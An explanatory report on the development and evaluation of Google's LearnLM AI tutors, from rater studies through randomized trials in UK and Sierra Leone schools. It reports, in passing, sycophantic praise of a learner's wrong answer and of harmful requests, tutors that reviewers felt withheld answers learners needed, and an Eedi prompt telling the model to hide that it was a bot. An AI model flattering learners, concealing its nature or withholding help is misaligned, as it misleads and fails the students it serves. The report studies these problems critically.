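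Later evidence suggests the frustration extends beyond these models. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score how far students followed the tutor's lead in 9,490 tutoring chats, on a scale from -1 to +1. Averages were 0.59 to 0.80 in datasets that researchers use as examples of good tutoring, but only 0.30 and 0.36 on two platforms where real students used chatbots instructed to guide them. Students often ignored the guiding question and asked for what they wanted.

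Neagu and colleagues argue that this is not necessarily bad for learning. A student who has been stuck for hours may need a direct answer, while another student with the same question is avoiding the work. A tutor or rater who sees only the chat may not be able to tell them apart.

### Brevity, correction and praise

The team shortened LearnLM-Tutor's messages to avoid walls of text. They averaged 298 tokens, the word fragments that models process, compared with 423 for Gemini 1.0. Raters also scored LearnLM-Tutor lower for speaking encouragingly, though the difference was not significant.

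Jurenka and colleagues offer two guesses about the cause but tested neither. Shorter messages get to the point faster and may leave less room for warmth. Alternatively, LearnLM-Tutor may have done worse because the team did not use reinforcement learning, which tunes a model toward replies that people prefer. But the team states in its model card that LearnLM-Tutor started from a Gemini 1.0 that had already gone through such training, so the second guess works only if the later fine-tuning weakened the effect.

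Training against sycophancy may have involved a similar trade-off. In one critic test, a learner reversed the charges of the sodium and chlorine ions in salt water. Gemini 1.0 replied that the learner seemed to have a good understanding, while LearnLM-Tutor corrected the charges. Raters scored LearnLM-Tutor higher for identifying mistakes and lower for identifying successes, but neither difference was significant, and the ratings for mistakes cover only 24 and 16 messages. The team suggests that this training may have made the tutor celebrate success less, but that is again a guess.

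Other tests only partly support the idea that the training made LearnLM-Tutor too reluctant to agree with students. On homework problems, critics found the tutor worse than Gemini 1.0 at recognizing a correct solution. In quizzes, however, it correctly acknowledged 82% of right answers, compared with 71% for Gemini 1.0.

The model was also too encouraging. Early versions sometimes answered a request for help with something harmful by calling it a great question, then declined because it was off-topic. The team treats this as clearly caused by the training conversations, which often responded warmly to learners' questions so that they would ask more. It removed praise for off-topic questions from the training data and added examples of better refusals. The failure rate on a set of harmful questions fell from 0.73 in the first version to 0.02 in the last.

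This was the easiest trade-off to settle, because nobody wants a tutor to praise a harmful request and a critic can easily detect praise. The trade-off between warmth and brevity is harder to settle because it is a matter of taste, and raters had low agreement about encouragement.

### The Arizona State University pilot

The team also tried the tutor in an online introduction to programming at Arizona State University, where it was offered as HallMate, a browser extension that drew on the course's videos and materials. The course was part of Study Hall, an open-enrollment program with learners aged 14 to 72. Of the 113 students who opted in, 74 used HallMate, some much more than others.

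Researchers interviewed ten active HallMate users. Eight used it to write, understand or debug code, and six to understand concepts. Nine preferred it to the other help available, mainly because it answered instantly, and three of them liked being able to ask anonymously. Half felt they had to check its facts or could not trust its answers. The interviewees had chosen to use HallMate and kept using it, so their preference for it is not surprising.

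The course's instructors had their own views on when to withhold an answer. When a student asked HallMate a quiz question, for example, the instructors wanted it to point to course resources or give pseudocode, an outline of a program in ordinary language. The team could not have learned these preferences from a general rule about not revealing answers.

Three of the ten students did not feel confident they could keep learning to code without HallMate, and one said they would have given up the course sooner without it. Teachers in the team's workshop had warned about this kind of dependence. But a struggling beginner could say the same about a good human tutor. The pilot also did not test what the students could program on their own.

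## Letting teachers define good teaching, and testing whether students learn (December 2024 to 2026)

Schools, education companies and government agencies asked to try the tutor after the team published its 2024 tests. The team studied their requests and held more than 20 follow-up interviews. The answers confirmed that good tutoring in one setting could be bad in another. In *LearnLM*, the team therefore stopped trying to train the model to teach in a single way and left the choice to the teacher or developer. It called this approach pedagogical instruction following, which means training a model to teach however its written instructions specify.

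There were practical reasons too. Developers mostly wanted a model that would follow instructions such as "do not give away the answer" even when a student tried to get around them. General models were also improving so fast that a developer who fine-tuned one for a single product would soon have to start again.

### How the training changed

Developers' prompts, or system instructions, take priority over anything the user types later. Some, such as a word limit, are easy to check. Instructions about teaching tend to be longer and vaguer, and they are harder for models to follow.

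The team rewrote its training conversations so that each began with its own system instruction describing the teaching in that conversation. With the student who got 3x = 25, one conversation might start with an instruction to let students find their own errors, and the tutor would ask the student to check the answer in the original equation. Another might start with an instruction to point out mistakes at once, and the tutor would do that. Both are good training examples, although under the 2024 rubrics one rater might have passed a reply that another failed. The instructions had to be specific because a model learns to ignore an instruction that doesn't help it predict the tutor's next message.

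The team also asked raters to judge how closely sample replies followed the instruction. It trained a reward model to predict these judgments and used that model for reinforcement learning, which the 2024 tutor's training had lacked. This worked much better than training on example conversations alone.

Finally, the team mixed its data into Gemini's training instead of fine-tuning a finished Gemini. Mixing the data in would have been awkward before, because ordinary users want direct answers and students often shouldn't get them. With the instruction attached, the model can learn both behaviors and when to use each. Some of the data went into Gemini 2.0 that December.

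### An instruction and what it asks for

In one of the team's test scenarios, a student in a beginners' Python course has written a program that miscounts vowels and consonants because it treats capital vowels, spaces and punctuation as consonants. The student pastes in the code, asks "Why doesn't this work?" and wants a quick fix. The writer of the system instruction tells the tutor to be brief and encouraging, and to guide the student without giving away the answer or the code. The writer also threatens to fire the tutor if its replies are too long or give too much away.

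A tutor following this instruction might ask which total goes up when the program reaches a question mark. Posting corrected code would break the instruction, even with a clear explanation. Corrected code could be the right reply under a different instruction, such as one for helping a professional who needs working code by noon.

### Experts in the role of learners

The team wrote 49 such scenarios, with advice from teachers and education companies. Experienced tutors with advanced degrees played the learners. Each played a scenario once with LearnLM, the new model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and once with a rival, in random order and without knowing which model they were using. Both models got the same instructions, materials and opening message. Other experts then read the transcripts, rated each tutor on 29 statements and compared the two. The study produced 2,360 conversations and 10,192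 assessments, but *LearnLM* gives inconsistent totals for the participants (186 or 168 role-players, and 248 or 228 reviewers).

On overall preference, reviewers favored LearnLM by 31% over GPT-4o, 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro and 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures are average positions on a seven-point scale, not shares of comparisons won, so the two smaller leads are fairly slight. The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most informative because the two models differed mainly in the added teaching data, whereas the two tutors in the earlier test of LearnLM-Tutor had also run on different prompts.

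The people who had played the learners were less impressed with LearnLM. They preferred it to GPT-4o but had no substantial preference between it and the other two models. Those who preferred LearnLM tended to say it challenged them and kept them on topic. One participant found it "a bit patronizing", and another thought it withheld answers "when it was clear the student needed it".

### What the instructions leave open

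The new approach deals well with the problem that good teaching varies. Teachers can use the same model whether they want errors pointed out immediately or want students to find them on their own, and Google doesn't have to decide which is right.

But somebody still has to write the instruction, a task Jurenka and colleagues had thought nobody could do completely. The instruction for a scenario on *Hamlet* tells the tutor to teach "at an appropriate level", which leaves the hard part, judging that level, to the model. Where an instruction is vague or incomplete, the model falls back on what it learned in training, so Google's choices still matter. The team also decided that in classroom scenarios the tutor must obey the teacher's instructions whatever the student wants, while in self-taught scenarios it has some freedom to defer to the learner.

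The reviewers also still used a general rubric, which can conflict with a particular instruction. In a smaller study with medical students, one instruction was to repeat key information "even if it feels redundant", but the team's rubric rewards a tutor that "avoids repeating information unnecessarily". A reviewer could decide that this repetition was necessary, but a tutor that followed the instruction would risk losing marks. The team added a separate question about which tutor followed its instructions better, which is probably a fairer test of what the team had trained the model to do.

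### The 2025 arena

In May 2025 the team ran a larger comparison, *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*. 189 educators played learners in 1,333 blind match-ups between Gemini 2.5 Pro and models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A pool of 206 experts reviewed the transcripts, with about three judging each match-up. Leaving out ties, they judged Gemini the better tutor 71.3% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 74.2% against OpenAI's o3, 81.8% against GPT-4o, and 61.0% against the version of GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT.

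Gemini also had the highest score on each of the five principles. Converted to percentages, its scores were 84.4% for active learning, 82.9% for curiosity, 82.8% for metacognition, 82.1% for cognitive load and 82.0% for adapting to the learner. It is a little surprising that the scores are so close, since raters in 2024 had agreed fairly well about engagement and hardly at all about curiosity. Gemini may have been equally good at all five, or the experts may partly have been scoring a general impression, as Pal Chowdhury and colleagues found with other tutors.

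Google was testing its own model, and its team wrote the scenarios and the rubric after adding its teaching data to Gemini. Hiding the models' names prevents brand loyalty from affecting the result, but the test could still favor the kind of teaching Google had trained for. In a separate test of spotting students' math mistakes, the team replaced the original grader, a version of GPT-4, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Gemini graded its own replies. Gemini came first with 87.4% overall, but it handled only 80.1% of wrong answers correctly, slightly below Claude's 80.7%.

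Educators who had just played the learner ranked Gemini and ChatGPT's model equally for helping them reach their learning goal, but the experts who read the same conversations preferred Gemini. One educator wrote of ChatGPT's model, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it a poor tutor. This disagreement is a good reason not to rely on learners' ratings, though it doesn't prove that students would have learned more from Gemini.

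The team had long used rubrics to judge whether a model resembled a very good human tutor, but it now argued that AI should complement teachers rather than approximate them. Students feel freer to refuse a chatbot than a person, which is a problem for Socratic questioning because it relies on the student to do most of the reasoning. The team suggested that AI tutors may need their own teaching methods.

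### The UK trial with Eedi

None of these tests measured whether students learned anything. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reported a randomized trial that did. Eedi runs an online math platform used in UK schools. Each of its multiple-choice questions has three wrong options, each matching a known misconception, so a wrong answer suggests which misconception the student has.

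The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five secondary schools. Eedi randomly assigned 91 of them to get a prewritten hint after a wrong answer, and 74 to get a tutor by text chat. For each session in the second group, the platform randomly chose either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM with a human supervisor. The 17 tutors did both jobs. When supervising, they could approve, edit or replace each of LearnLM's messages before the student saw it.

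Eedi's prompt is a working example of pedagogical instruction following. Eedi gave LearnLM the student's wrong answer and the likely misconception, and told it to use short Socratic messages, ask one question at a time and never give the answer. Eedi also told it not to let students know that it was a bot. In 2024 the LearnLM team had worked to stop its tutor from posing as a human, so developers can use instructions to undo choices the model's makers once thought important. The students did know from the consent process that their tutors might use AI, and a person approved every message.

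Tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. A later review found no harmful content and five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. One draft misstated a student's answer about the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and another included the Chinese word for triangle. The true error rate may be somewhat higher, because the reviewers looked for errors only among the 926 drafts that tutors had changed, and would have missed any error a tutor approved without noticing.

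Pacing was the most common reason for a change, accounting for 44.3% of edits, or about one in nine of all drafts. Typically a student had found the answer and wanted to move on, while LearnLM's draft called for an explanation of why it was right. All five tutors the researchers interviewed raised this problem. The team had struggled with the same trade-off in 2024, and here the supervising tutor settled it case by case.

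The students' results, adjusted for their earlier performance, were as follows.

| Share of students answering correctly | Prewritten hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the same unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of tutoring clearly beat hints on the first two measures. The last row attracted the most interest because it shows how students did on a new topic without help. On that measure, LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from -1.4 to +12.4. Given the data and the team's statistical model, there is a 95% chance that the true difference lies in that range. The team estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better at all. This is encouraging, but the result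 is compatible with no difference, so the team's phrase "a clear advantage" is too strong.

Another reason for caution is that the last comparison covers only students who started the next unit on the same day, which happened after about 70% of LearnLM sessions and 75% of human ones. The gap may be due to chance, but if longer questioning led some struggling students to stop for the day, their absence from the comparison would make LearnLM look better than it was.

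### Which behaviors caused the learning

The trial is good evidence that supervised LearnLM was at least roughly as effective as these human tutors over a few weeks of math, but much weaker evidence of why. The tutors praised LearnLM's Socratic questions, and three of the five interviewed said that supervising it had taught them something. One used to try to identify the misconception herself, and now saw the value of asking why the student chose an answer. Socratic questioning is therefore a plausible cause of the 5.5-point difference, if the difference is real.

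Besides the questions, the two kinds of session differed in that a tutor reviewed LearnLM's messages, so students got what the model and the tutor produced together. If the tutors' edits stopped students from giving up, then knowing when to break the Socratic rule may have mattered as much as the rule. Tutors could also use what they learned from LearnLM in their own sessions, which would make the measured difference too small.

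To find out whether a behavior causes learning, researchers would have to vary only that behavior. They could, for example, randomly assign some students to a tutor that asks for an explanation after every right answer and others to a tutor that lets them move on. This experiment would be fairly easy to set up with a model that reliably follows teaching instructions, because the two tutors' instructions would differ by only one sentence.

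### The larger follow-up

Eedi and Google DeepMind began a second trial in April 2026, but it varies the information the AI tutor is given about the student, not how it teaches. The registered plan, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), has four groups. One gets standard materials, one gets human tutors, and two get a supervised AI tutor. In one AI group, the tutor is given only the current question, answer and misconception, while in the other it is also given the student's past performance and misconceptions. Comparing the two AI groups tests whether the student's history adds anything to good teaching instructions.

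The design fixes several weaknesses of the first trial. Students stay in one group throughout, and the main outcome is an independent standardized math test. The trial was planned for 1,200 students, but *Launched*, Eedi's announcement of it, gives the number as 1,525. Eedi Labs calculated that 1,200 students would give a 99.2% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the AI groups, but only a 58.6% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1. Finding no difference would therefore not rule out a small benefit. Eedi promised results for summer 2026 and in the meantime described the first trial's findings as "signposts, not conclusions".

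### Evidence from other classrooms

Google has also tested Gemini without a human approving each message. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by the LearnLM team and Fab AI, reports a randomized trial with 1,763 junior secondary students in Sierra Leone. Teachers used Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that leads students through a problem, in about half of their math lessons for eight weeks. Math scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to the control group. This estimate includes every student in the assigned classes, regardless of how much they used the feature.

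This trial is unusual because it links a learning outcome to a count of tutor behaviors. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, reports that 76% of Gemini's messages asked a guiding question and only 2% gave a direct solution. But the control classes did not use a version of Gemini that gave answers freely, so the gain can only be attributed to the whole package of software, lesson plans and teachers who led the discussion. Students who were already stronger at math gained most, even though the tutor is supposed to adapt to the learner.

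Independent evidence is mixed. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, searched more than 800 papers and found only 20 with strong causal evidence, including the Eedi trial. Students usually did better while they had AI, but results were mixed when researchers tested them without it. Tools designed to guide students looked more promising than general chatbots. This fits a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, in which students with an unrestricted AI tutor improved while using it, then did worse without it than students who had never had it. Eedi cites that study as a reason for its own restrictions. By the November update of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), the number of causal studies had grown to 52, including five of students in American schools.

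Human involvement may explain some of the variation. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) reports that emerging research points to the human tutor's level of involvement as a key factor, and Eedi's tutors were very involved. On December 1, 2026, Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* covered a study in which an AI tool struggled to give students good feedback.

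The most worrying result comes from a randomized trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a large American university, reported in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course's online system by 0.90. Students may have used the tutor in place of the course. Raters using the LearnLM rubric could not detect that harm, because they see only the conversation, and a student can have an excellent conversation and still skip the reading.
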